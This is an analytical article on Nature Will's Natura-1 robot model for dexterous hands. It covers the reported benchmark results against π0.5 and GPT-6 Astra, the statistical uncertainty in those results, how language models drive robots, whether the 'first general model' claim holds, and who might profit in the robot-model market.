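Outsiders couldn't run π0.7, so Nature Will compared Natura-1 with two models that it could get: π0.5, an older robot model from Physical Intelligence, and GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The company designed the test itself and ran it on real robots. The test has twelve measures in three groups: dexterous manipulation, instruction following and long-horizon tasks (jobs with many steps). LatePost gives the overall success rates:

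| Model | With dexterous hands | With grippers |
|---|---|---|
| Natura-1 | 53.4% | Not reported |
| Natura-1 with memory and error correction | 59.1% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | No scorable result | 16.7% |
| π0.5 | No scorable result | 13.5% |

Natura-1 led by a wide margin on all twelve measures, most of all in dexterous manipulation. Its lead in the other two groups is perhaps more surprising, because LatePost thinks language-based models have a natural advantage there.

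It is unclear which tasks the test included, how often each model attempted them, how the company scored the attempts and what the exact results were in each group. These details could greatly change what the 53.4% average means. For example, it could come from three groups at about 53% each, or from 80% for dexterity, 50% for instructions and 30% for long tasks. A model with the second set of results would appeal much less to someone who wants a robot for long jobs.

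The success rate also depends on the scoring rules, such as whether a parcel packed with one flap loose counts as a success. LatePost uses the term "success rate", so Nature Will probably gave no credit for partly finished work. If so, a 53.4% success rate is harder to reach than a 53.4% progress score, the kind of score used in EgoScale and EgoSteer.

### Memory and error correction

In its simplest form, a policy chooses each movement from the current camera image and the instruction. Sometimes that isn't enough. Once the lid is on a teapot, the camera can't see whether there are leaves inside, so a robot without memory might add them twice. With memory, the policy becomes

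a = π(o, m, ℓ)

where m, the new term, is a record of what happened earlier. The record might be a few old images, a written note such as "leaves added", or a list of numbers that the network keeps updating.

Machine Heart's *以未来几何推演物理交互* (2026), an article on a rival model called E0.5, explains why many policies don't detect their errors and so can't correct them. A robot that only strings together movements from demonstrations goes through a fixed number of steps without checking whether it has finished. E0.5, from the Chinese company X-Era AI (拓元智慧), learns to predict the 3D layout of the scene after each batch of movements. According to the article, it keeps comparing the prediction with what the camera shows. If a charger cable should be in the box but is still hanging over the edge, the robot can try again.

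*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) makes a similar criticism of VLAs and WAMs in general, and argues that they are good at producing movements but often weak at planning long jobs and judging their own progress.

Nature Will's own method is unclear, and so is the source of the extra 5.7 points. Memory should help most with long tasks. If the three groups count equally and only the long tasks improved, their success rate rose by about 17 points. If all three groups improved equally and a typical task had ten steps, the success rate of each step only had to rise from 93.9% to 94.9%.

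GPT-6 Astra presumably had some of both abilities already, since a language model can keep earlier observations in its context and reason about them. So 59.1% is probably the fairer figure to compare with GPT-6 Astra's 16.7%, while 53.4% is fairer for π0.5.

### How precise the scores are

A robot that succeeds half the time won't succeed in exactly 50 of 100 attempts, any more than a coin will land heads exactly 50 times. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the usual 95% range for its true success rate is

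p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.534 and n = 100, the square root is about 0.05, so the range extends about ten points either way. Four times as many attempts only halve it:

| Attempts | Margin | 95% range around 53.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | ±13 points | 41–66% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 44–63% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 49–58% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 50–56% |

The table starts at 58 attempts because that is the smallest number that can give a success rate that rounds to 53.4%, assuming the score is simply successes divided by attempts.

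Robot tests are often in the lower part of this range, because somebody has to reset the objects after every attempt. X-Era AI gave each policy 120 attempts across two robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, or ten for each combination if it divided them evenly. In one combination, putting away an unfamiliar charger and cable with a humanoid robot, E0.5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and π0.5 in 30%. That would be five successes against three, a difference that could easily be luck.

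For the difference between two models, the margin combines the uncertainty in both scores:

±1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Natura-1's basic version beat GPT-6 Astra by 36.7 points. The margin of error for the difference is about 12 points with 100 attempts per model and 16 with 58, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra's 3.2-point lead over π0.5 is well within the margin of error at 100 attempts, so it is not good evidence that a general-purpose model beats a robot model.

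The 5.7-point improvement from memory and error correction is also uncertain, because at 100 attempts per version it has a margin of error of nearly 14 points. Nature Will would need about 580 attempts per version for the range to exclude zero. It would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks from the same starting positions, because that would remove some of the noise.

Each of the twelve measures is less precise than the overall score because it rests on fewer attempts. With 20 attempts, a score of 50% has a margin of error of 22 points. Natura-1's lead on all twelve is still good evidence that it is better than its rivals. If it were only as good as a particular rival, and the measures were independent, it would beat that rival on all twelve about once in 4,000 tests.

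All these calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't if the robot repeats the same tasks. Suppose Nature Will tested 20 tasks five times each, and every task either always worked or never worked. The repeats would add no information about how the model does on other tasks, so the margin of error would be 22 points instead of ten. The number of different tasks matters more than the number of attempts when testing a model that is supposed to be general.

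### A robot model from 2025

Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in April 2025, almost 18 months before Natura-1. Black, Brown and colleagues describe it in *π0.5* as a VLA that can work in new homes after training on robot movements and other kinds of data. It is a sensible baseline because anyone can download it and many teams test against it. But it is old for this field, and Physical Intelligence has since introduced π*0.6, which improves through its own experience on robots, and π0.7.

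Its 13.5% success rate is far below the rates X-Era AI measured for the same model, about 72% on a two-armed robot and 62% on a humanoid.

The main reason is probably that X-Era AI first trained π0.5 on the tasks it was testing. X Square Robot, another Chinese developer, notes in its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* that developers almost always report results for pretrained VLAs after such training. The test is much harder for a model that gets only an instruction. Even with the training, π0.5's success rate on X-Era AI's humanoid fell from 77% in familiar conditions to 47% with new objects and positions.

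π0.5's score of 13.5% is not suspicious, but the comparison is fair only if the two models had similar preparation. Nature Will post-trained Natura-1 on robot data, presumably from its own robots. It is unclear whether π0.5 was trained on any data from the gripper robot it had to control. If it wasn't, its score partly measures how well it performs with an unfamiliar arm and unfamiliar camera positions. It is also unclear whether Natura-1 had been trained on any of the tasks behind the twelve measures. It may have been trained on some, since Machine Heart describes the long-horizon part of the evaluation as a test of trained skills.

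Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on robots with grippers, so the model never learned to set 20 finger joints. Its "no scorable result" with dexterous hands therefore doesn't mean that it failed every trial.

An open model that already controls fingers, such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1, would have been a better comparison. EgoSteer is now public as well. Nature Will could adapt either model to its own hands with the same robot data it used for Natura-1. Any remaining performance gap would then be a much better measure of the value of a million hours of video and 50 billion parameters.

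### How a language model drives a robot

GPT-6 Astra was an even stranger choice for comparison. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as a leading model for using computers, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and lists no benchmarks that involve a robot.

A language model produces text, and a robot's motors need numbers, so engineers have to connect the two. They usually do this by giving the model a set of tools, which are small programs it can call by name. *MAESTRO*, a system that lets a vision-language model run a robot, has tools for perception, reasoning, control and image editing, and can also call on ready-made robot policies. If someone asks a robot of this kind to pick up a red cup, it might go like this:

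1. The program sends the model a camera image, the instruction and a list of the tools.
2. The model calls a tool that finds the red cup and returns a mask, meaning the set of pixels that belong to it.
3. Another tool estimates how far away each pixel is. Together with the mask, this gives the cup's position in the room.
4. The model writes a command to move the gripper to that position and close it.
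5. Ordinary robot software calculates which joint angles will put the gripper there, and moves the arm smoothly to them.
6. The program sends a new image, and the model decides what to do next.

The language model needs no robot training for this, because it contributes only general knowledge and reasoning. But each round of looking, thinking and writing is likely to take seconds, while Natura-1 takes a tenth of a second, so the language model can't respond in time when a cup begins to slip.

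This method also suits a gripper much better than a hand. A two-jaw gripper can simply be told to close, but a hand with 20 finger joints needs an angle for each joint, and the right angles depend on the object. Unless Nature Will supplied a tool that turned "grasp the cup" into finger positions, GPT-6 Astra would have had to write out the angles itself. That may be why it got no scorable result with the hands.

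#### Writing a program instead

A language model can also write the control program in advance. *具身操控双双封0* (Sina Tech 新浪科技, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra wrote Python code for a two-armed ARX robot to pour water, wipe a whiteboard and lift a rubbish bag. The researchers had the code debugged in a simulation, then froze it and ran it on the real robot. The program carried out most of the movement by itself and called the model only at set points, to locate objects from camera images.

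GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85.6% of the real attempts. Nature Will measured only 16.7%, though on different tasks and probably with a different procedure. A language model's score on a robot therefore depends heavily on which tools it has and whether it can write code and test it first. It is unclear what Nature Will allowed. If GPT-6 Astra had to send one movement at a time on tasks it was seeing for the first time, it might score well above 16.7% with more help.

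The experiment was part of a new benchmark, Robots' Last Exam (RLE). Language models did much worse on the benchmark's main test, which uses complete jobs in simulated workplaces, such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. Nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, attempted 16 jobs with a simulated two-armed robot, and none finished any of them. Each model had only one try per job, so the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

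The researchers then removed the arms and base and let the models steer two free-floating grippers. Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. The difference between the two setups suggests that the models have more trouble controlling a body, whose joints limit where the grippers can go, than working out what the job requires.

Fable 5.2 used 38% of its tool calls to work with code and files, for example to process images so that it could see more clearly. On the long jobs, GPT-6.2 Astra only sent movement commands and asked for more camera images. Fable 5.2's method took about five hours per job and used around 54 million input tokens and 850,000 output tokens. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, that many tokens would cost nearly $600 before any discount for repeated input.

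RLE also tested 80 separate steps taken from the jobs, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Opus 5.5 passed almost half of them, although it had finished only two of the 16 whole jobs. GPT-6 Astra passed more than a fifth of the steps and finished none of the jobs. In a whole job, each step starts from the state the model left after the previous one, so a cup that is slightly out of place can ruin a later step. Errors could carry over in the same way in Nature Will's long-horizon tasks, so a score for those would mean much less if the testers tidied up between steps.

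### What the gap can show

Natura-1 very probably does better on Nature Will's tasks than π0.5 and GPT-6 Astra did as the company ran them, but the reason is much less clear. Natura-1 is newer than π0.5 and, unlike GPT-6 Astra, was built for robots. It also used better hands than either model and may have had more preparation.

The hardware alone could account for a good part of the gap, since a gripper can't do many of the movements that fingers can. If the dexterity group made up a third of the score and were impossible with grippers, GPT-6 Astra's 16.7% would correspond to 25% on the other two groups, and π0.5's 13.5% to about 20%.

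Nature Will could find out how much the grippers mattered by having a person steer the gripper robot through every task. If the person can't do a task either, the model's failure on it isn't evidence about the model's ability. Similarly, before the RLE team adds a job to its test, a reference program that can read the simulation's internal state must complete the whole job, which proves that a solution exists.

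The comparison also leaves out the models that would matter most. LatePost lists π0.7, Helix-02 (from the humanoid maker Figure), GEN-1.5 and DYNA-2 as models that the public couldn't call directly. It correctly concludes that the results are better for showing Natura-1's strengths than for ranking the industry. The results also don't establish that Natura-1 beats the leading models that anyone can test, because Nature Will's published comparison covers only two models, at least one of which was long out of date.

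### Tests that other people run

LatePost blames the limited comparison partly on the lack of a third-party benchmark that the industry trusts. There were many shared tests in 2026, but most don't suit a model for 20-joint hands. Machine Heart's headline *RoboTwin第一、RoboDojo领跑* (2026) reports a first place on one of these tests, RoboTwin, which runs in simulation, and a lead on another, RoboDojo.

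Two shared tests that started in 2025 use real robots. In RoboArena, people at several universities run pairs of policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. RoboChallenge keeps a set of robots that developers can control over the internet. Both began with robots that had grippers, so Nature Will would have had to retrain Natura-1 for a different robot body before entering.

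The best match is probably HandsOn, a Tsinghua University team's benchmark of 66 tasks for dexterous hands. Machine Heart's *清华团队构建HandsOn灵巧操作基准* (2026) presents it as a response to earlier tests of robot manipulation, most of which focused on grippers. The article appeared on 25 October, twelve days after Natura-1's release, which may be why the company built its own test.

A simulated test could be useful too, if the simulation is good. In RLE's experiment with water, whiteboards and rubbish bags, the real robot's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points below the simulated one on each job, which is close enough to tell a good policy from a poor one. But those jobs used grippers, and it is harder to simulate many small, changing contacts between fingers and an object. A model that learned from real camera images might also do badly on computer-generated ones for reasons that wouldn't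 affect it in a real kitchen.

Natura-1 doesn't seem to have appeared on any of these benchmarks by early December, and no outsider seems to have published a trial of it. Nature Will plans to let people try the robot in person, which could help even without a formal benchmark. Twenty tasks chosen by visitors would usually be enough to tell a robot that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds one time in six, as long as somebody published the result of every attempt.

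## Is it the first general model of the physical world?

The headline of Nature Will's press release calls Natura-1 the "First General Foundation Model for the Physical World". Whether that is true depends mostly on what the words mean, so trials by visitors could show how often Natura-1 succeeds, but not whether the headline is right.

"Foundation model" is the least controversial part of the claim, because Natura-1's training fits the term, even though only Nature Will can adapt the model so far. "The physical world" is too broad, since it includes cars and the weather, while Natura-1 controls robot hands. LatePost also calls Natura-1 a foundation model for dexterous robot hands, which is more accurate.

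### What "general" could mean

Developers use "general" in at least four ways:

| Meaning | What Natura-1 has shown |
|---|---|
| Many tasks | Six trained jobs on film, and success in about half of a broader test |
| Many settings | Little so far; it is unclear how many places the tests covered |
| Many robots | Nothing so far; its known results all come from 20-joint hands |
| Predicting and reasoning about physics | Nothing directly; it trained on video, but there seem to be no published tests of its predictions |

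*Robots that Master Physics via Self-Learning*, from Eka, a start-up also working on dexterity, defines "general" as "One brain that works across objects, tasks, and environments". Natura-1 has a fair claim to working across tasks. A system built for one job would fail most of a test with twelve measures, so its 53.4% success rate suggests some generality, though how much depends on how varied the tasks were.

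Other models have been shown working on a wider range of robots. According to gmagazine, Dyna tested DYNA-2 on arms with grippers, the same arms with 20-joint hands, and a semi-humanoid prototype. Dream-1 can control two-armed robots it never trained on, as long as they have grippers.

Showing generality in all these respects at once takes a lot of testing. Twenty tasks, ten rooms and five robots make 1,000 combinations. A developer that tries every task with one robot in one room has covered 2% of them.

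The broadest definition comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, wants a single base model that can direct a robot serving tea, predict what a pedestrian will do and help to develop drugs, according to *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (Beijing Daily, 2026). Natura-1 doesn't attempt this, but Nature Will's own definition of physical AGI includes prediction and reasoning, so that part of the goal is also the company's.

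Beijing Daily gives the example of a cup near the edge of a table. A good model should predict that the cup may fall and break, and that the consequences will be different if it has a lid on. Natura-1 could show similar knowledge by carrying an open cup more carefully than a closed one.

No common scale exists for comparing how general these models are, so for now "general" mostly describes what a developer is aiming for. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models use incompatible action spaces and prediction targets, and that data sets and tasks follow different conventions.

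### Who was first?

Much of the headline's vocabulary was already in use. NVIDIA subtitled *GR00T N1* (2025) "An Open Foundation Model for Generalist Humanoid Robots", and Eka describes itself as "building a Foundation Model for the physical world". Three other projects from the months before Natura-1 overlap with its claim more closely:

| Date (2026) | Model | Wording | When the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
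| 12 June | Physis-v0.1 (BAAI) | 全球首个通用世界基座模型, "the world's first general world base model" | If "general" means predicting physical events in many fields |
| 10 August | DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | 超过 100 万小时, "more than a million hours" of first-person human video | If the amount of human video is what counts; it was ahead of Natura-1 |
| 23 September | Large Physics Model (XIRRA) | 原生物理基础模型, "native physical foundation model" | Not yet, because the model is still a plan |
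| 13 October | Natura-1 (Nature Will) | "First General Foundation Model for the Physical World" | Possibly, if it means new tasks with many-jointed hands |

The date for DYNA-2 is its release date, and the date for XIRRA is that of a news report. Machine Heart, the source of the wording for DYNA-2, describes the data but doesn't claim that DYNA-2 was first.

**Physis-v0.1** predicts the next physical state much as a language model predicts the next word. According to the Securities Times, an encoder converts video, depth images, 3D point clouds, and force and touch readings into one internal description of the scene, and the model predicts how that description will change. It supports long chains of prediction in more than 50 complex scenarios.

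Physis therefore has a better claim than Natura-1 to the phrase "physical world". But predicting that a cup will fall is different from catching it, and BAAI released a separate model, RoboBrain Orca, as a brain for robots. BAAI also often uses the phrase "world's first", which can fit almost any new model if the category is narrow enough. The institute used it for a neuroscience model at the same conference, and Beijing Daily calls a 2025 BAAI model the world's first "native multimodal" world model.

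Natura-1 was not the first robot model pretrained on this much video, because DYNA-2 came earlier. LatePost counts at most three earlier robot models pretrained on a million hours of first-person video, so Natura-1 was between second and fourth. The article adds that Nature Will probably reached that amount faster than any other team, nine months after its founding. That claim to a first is more believable, but it is about the company rather than the model.

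**XIRRA** (息壤开物) has the most ambitious plan. Its founder, Li Yin, was chief technology officer for large models at Huawei's cloud business. According to 智东西, the company wants one base model that works across tasks, robot bodies and settings, and later extends to driving, extreme weather and drug molecules. The theory behind it is the Bellman equation, which is standard in reinforcement learning:

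V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r is the immediate reward for action a, and P is the probability that the action leads to a new situation s′. The sum covers all possible new situations, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot moving a metal part saves a second with a loose grip but often drops the part, so a firm grip has the higher total value. XIRRA aims to have one model learn the prediction P, the value V and the policy that picks the best action, which would cover all four meanings of "general".

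XIRRA raised several hundred million yuan in two months, at a valuation of $500 million. Its one good test result so far is first place for the accuracy of movement paths in one track of WorldArena 2.0, a benchmark for world models. That track judges the quality of generated video, so the result is weak evidence of how well XIRRA's model would control a robot.

Nature Will justifies its label by saying that Natura-1 is neither a VLA nor a WAM. That is an argument about the model's design and has little to do with whether it was first. It also doesn't show that the model is general, since a new design can be narrow or general. The Chinese notice in DoNews uses the same label without "first", so the claim to be first may come only from the English headline.

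A narrower claim, that Natura-1 is the first general policy for dexterous hands, would be easier to defend. Nature Will's team told Machine Heart that earlier work mostly fell into two camps, general policies for grippers and dexterous systems built for one task. But in May, Genesis AI presented GENE-26.5 as a foundation model for robotics with "unmatched dexterity", and the company's chief executive said that robots could "for the first time ever" do what only human hands could. DYNA-2 has also controlled 20-joint hands, but with robot data for each task. Natura-1 may well be the first model pretrained on a million hours of video to attempt new tasks with such hands without robot data for each one.

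### Kapoor's middle layer

Being first matters less if this kind of model doesn't last. Ashish Kapoor, the chief executive of General Robotics, thinks disruption may come to the middle layer of his three-layer cake, where Koetsier places models such as Natura-1. Kapoor seems to put general AI models like GPT-6 on one side of that layer and the work of fitting a robot to a particular job on the other.

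General models might learn to control robots well enough that nobody needs the middle layer, a separate robot model. Or robot models might become so plentiful that their makers can't charge much for them. Koetsier expects that if Natura-1 works as promised, the value will shift to making robots useful for individual jobs and companies.

Kapoor has an interest in this outcome. General Robotics sells a platform called GRID, which automates much of the engineering needed to set up a robot. The company has about a dozen customers and revenue in the millions of dollars, according to *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets* (Bishop, 2026). GRID combines AI models with other components, so cheaper models would help the company. The prediction could still be right, and the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

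#### The case for general models

In November, OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. A spokesperson told Shao (*OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026) that the company's researchers began the year expecting progress to come from video models such as Sora. They changed their minds when general models, including GPT-6 Astra, worked on robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

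OpenAI is also cutting costs before a possible stock market listing, so the decision is weaker evidence than it first appears. But the company still plans to build a humanoid robot, and test results support its change of mind. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an NVIDIA study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra had a 74.8% success rate on a simulated manipulation benchmark, while specialised robot models on the same leaderboard scored 51.0%.

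This doesn't contradict Nature Will's test, in which GPT-6 Astra did far worse than Natura-1 but slightly better than π0.5. A general model can beat many older robot models and still lose to a newer one that is better at controlling hands.

General models can also control robots without grippers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials on real robots with one or two arms, grippers, dexterous hands, a wheeled base and a humanoid body. GPT-6 Astra worked on a wide range of these robots, more variety than Natura-1 has shown, but its success rate depended heavily on the task.

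#### The case for hand models

Many of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra fails need fingers. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (Mu, 2026) covers a conference talk in Shanghai where Xu Huazhe, founder of the start-up 破壳机器人, described testing the model on a robot arm. It could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but it couldn't stack boxes, fold clothes or use chopsticks to move another object. Xu calls complex physical contact the "last position" that robotics companies still hold.

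The robotics company Galbot found something similar in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). When GPT-6 Astra controlled a hand directly, it struggled to coordinate the contacts between the fingers and the object. Combined with a learned policy, it succeeded in five of ten dexterous trials. With only ten trials, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way, so the result mainly shows that the combination can work.

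*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that general reasoning helped but didn't guarantee reliable control of a particular body. GPT-6 Astra was competitive on several benchmarks without any training for them, but it fell well behind trained policies on RoboCasa GR1, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid.

Speed is an even clearer problem. In one of Galbot's simulations, 30 seconds of movement by a humanoid took 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, averaging almost 40 seconds each. That is one decision for every 0.12 seconds of movement, close to Natura-1's rate. But the simulation had to be paused for the calls, which took about two and three-quarter hours in total. The model was more than 300 times too slow to control the robot in real time. If the time per call halved every six months, it would take over four years to become fast enough.

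#### Are these advantages permanent?

Natura-1 is probably not the first general model of the physical world. Robot models have become much faster at a similar size. In 2023 the largest version of Google's RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands a second on four chips outside the robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Natura-1 has nearly as many parameters and produces ten a second. OpenAI could also train a small, fast model to imitate its large one.

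The training data isn't much of a barrier either. At market prices, a million hours of human video would cost at most about 0.4% of OpenAI's operating loss in its most recent quarter, which was reportedly $10.9 billion. Collecting the video, matching it to robot hands and testing the results require expertise, but OpenAI has robotics researchers and could hire more.

Wang Qian, who runs X Square Robot, made the best reply to this at the Shanghai conference. Wang argued that a general AI company that wants to succeed in robotics will have to collect physical data, build simulations and tests, and deal with hardware, by which point it is just another robotics company. This is a good argument that the specialised work will remain necessary, but it gives little reason to expect start-ups like Nature Will to be the ones doing it.

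For the next few years, it seems most likely that a general model will interpret the request, plan the job and detect mistakes, while a faster model moves the fingers. Han Zheng of the start-up 苏度科技 expects something like this, and stresses that the movement skills have to be reliable as well as general, because a good plan is useless if the robot drops things. Natura-1 could be the faster model, but that would bring back the split between planning and movement that Nature Will designed it to avoid. If GPT-6 or its successor did the planning, customers might also prefer a smaller hand model that didn't use capacity for language.

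Other people in the industry expect change to come quickly. Zhu Zheng, chief scientist of GigaAI (极佳视界), thinks companies working only on robot or world models have one to two years to meet expectations. TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* reports that the head of Unitree expects the breakthrough within the same period, powered by GPT-7. Unitree sells robot bodies and would benefit if someone else supplied good AI to control them.

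### Who would earn the money?

If general models take over hand control, the firms that fit robots to particular jobs will pay companies like OpenAI to run the robots, and independent makers of hand models will have little left to sell.

Even if hand models remain better, their makers will still have to compete with each other. At Dream Labs' starting price, Dream-1 costs about $12,000 a year for a robot that works 4,000 hours. General models are far more expensive for now. The most successful method in Robots' Last Exam would cost roughly $120 an hour at OpenAI's list prices. Nature Will could charge more than Dream Labs for jobs that grippers can't do, but open models for dexterous hands, such as EgoSteer, will limit how much more.

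Firms that fit robots to specific jobs have data that is harder to copy. According to O'Shei's summary, the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake says companies working on factory floors gather data about each site that general data sets can't reproduce. SiliconANGLE reports that General Robotics stores the tasks and failures from each installation for use in later ones. The work can also pay well. 智东西 credits Li Yin's earlier teams with more than 200 industrial AI projects worth over a billion yuan, or an average of around five million yuan ($700,000) each.

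But AI can make this work cheaper too. General Robotics advertises that it has cut set-up from a month to hours, and customers will eventually expect to pay only for those hours. A hand model that worked zero-shot would need even less fitting. Koetsier's prediction therefore depends on models being good enough to become widely available while still needing set-up.

Natura-1 is still far from working out of the box. At a 53.4% success rate, a robot that attempted 1,000 jobs a day would fail 466 times, compared with ten times at 99%, and someone would have to deal with each failure. Any company that closes that gap at a particular factory, including the model's maker, can charge for it. Skild AI, a model maker valued at $14 billion, already has hundreds of robots running in factories, and its co-founder expects progress to come one deployment at a time, according to Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT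 moment" for robots is already here*. Nature Will could do the same, perhaps starting with its shareholder CATL, a battery maker with plenty of assembly work, though neither company seems to have announced such a plan.
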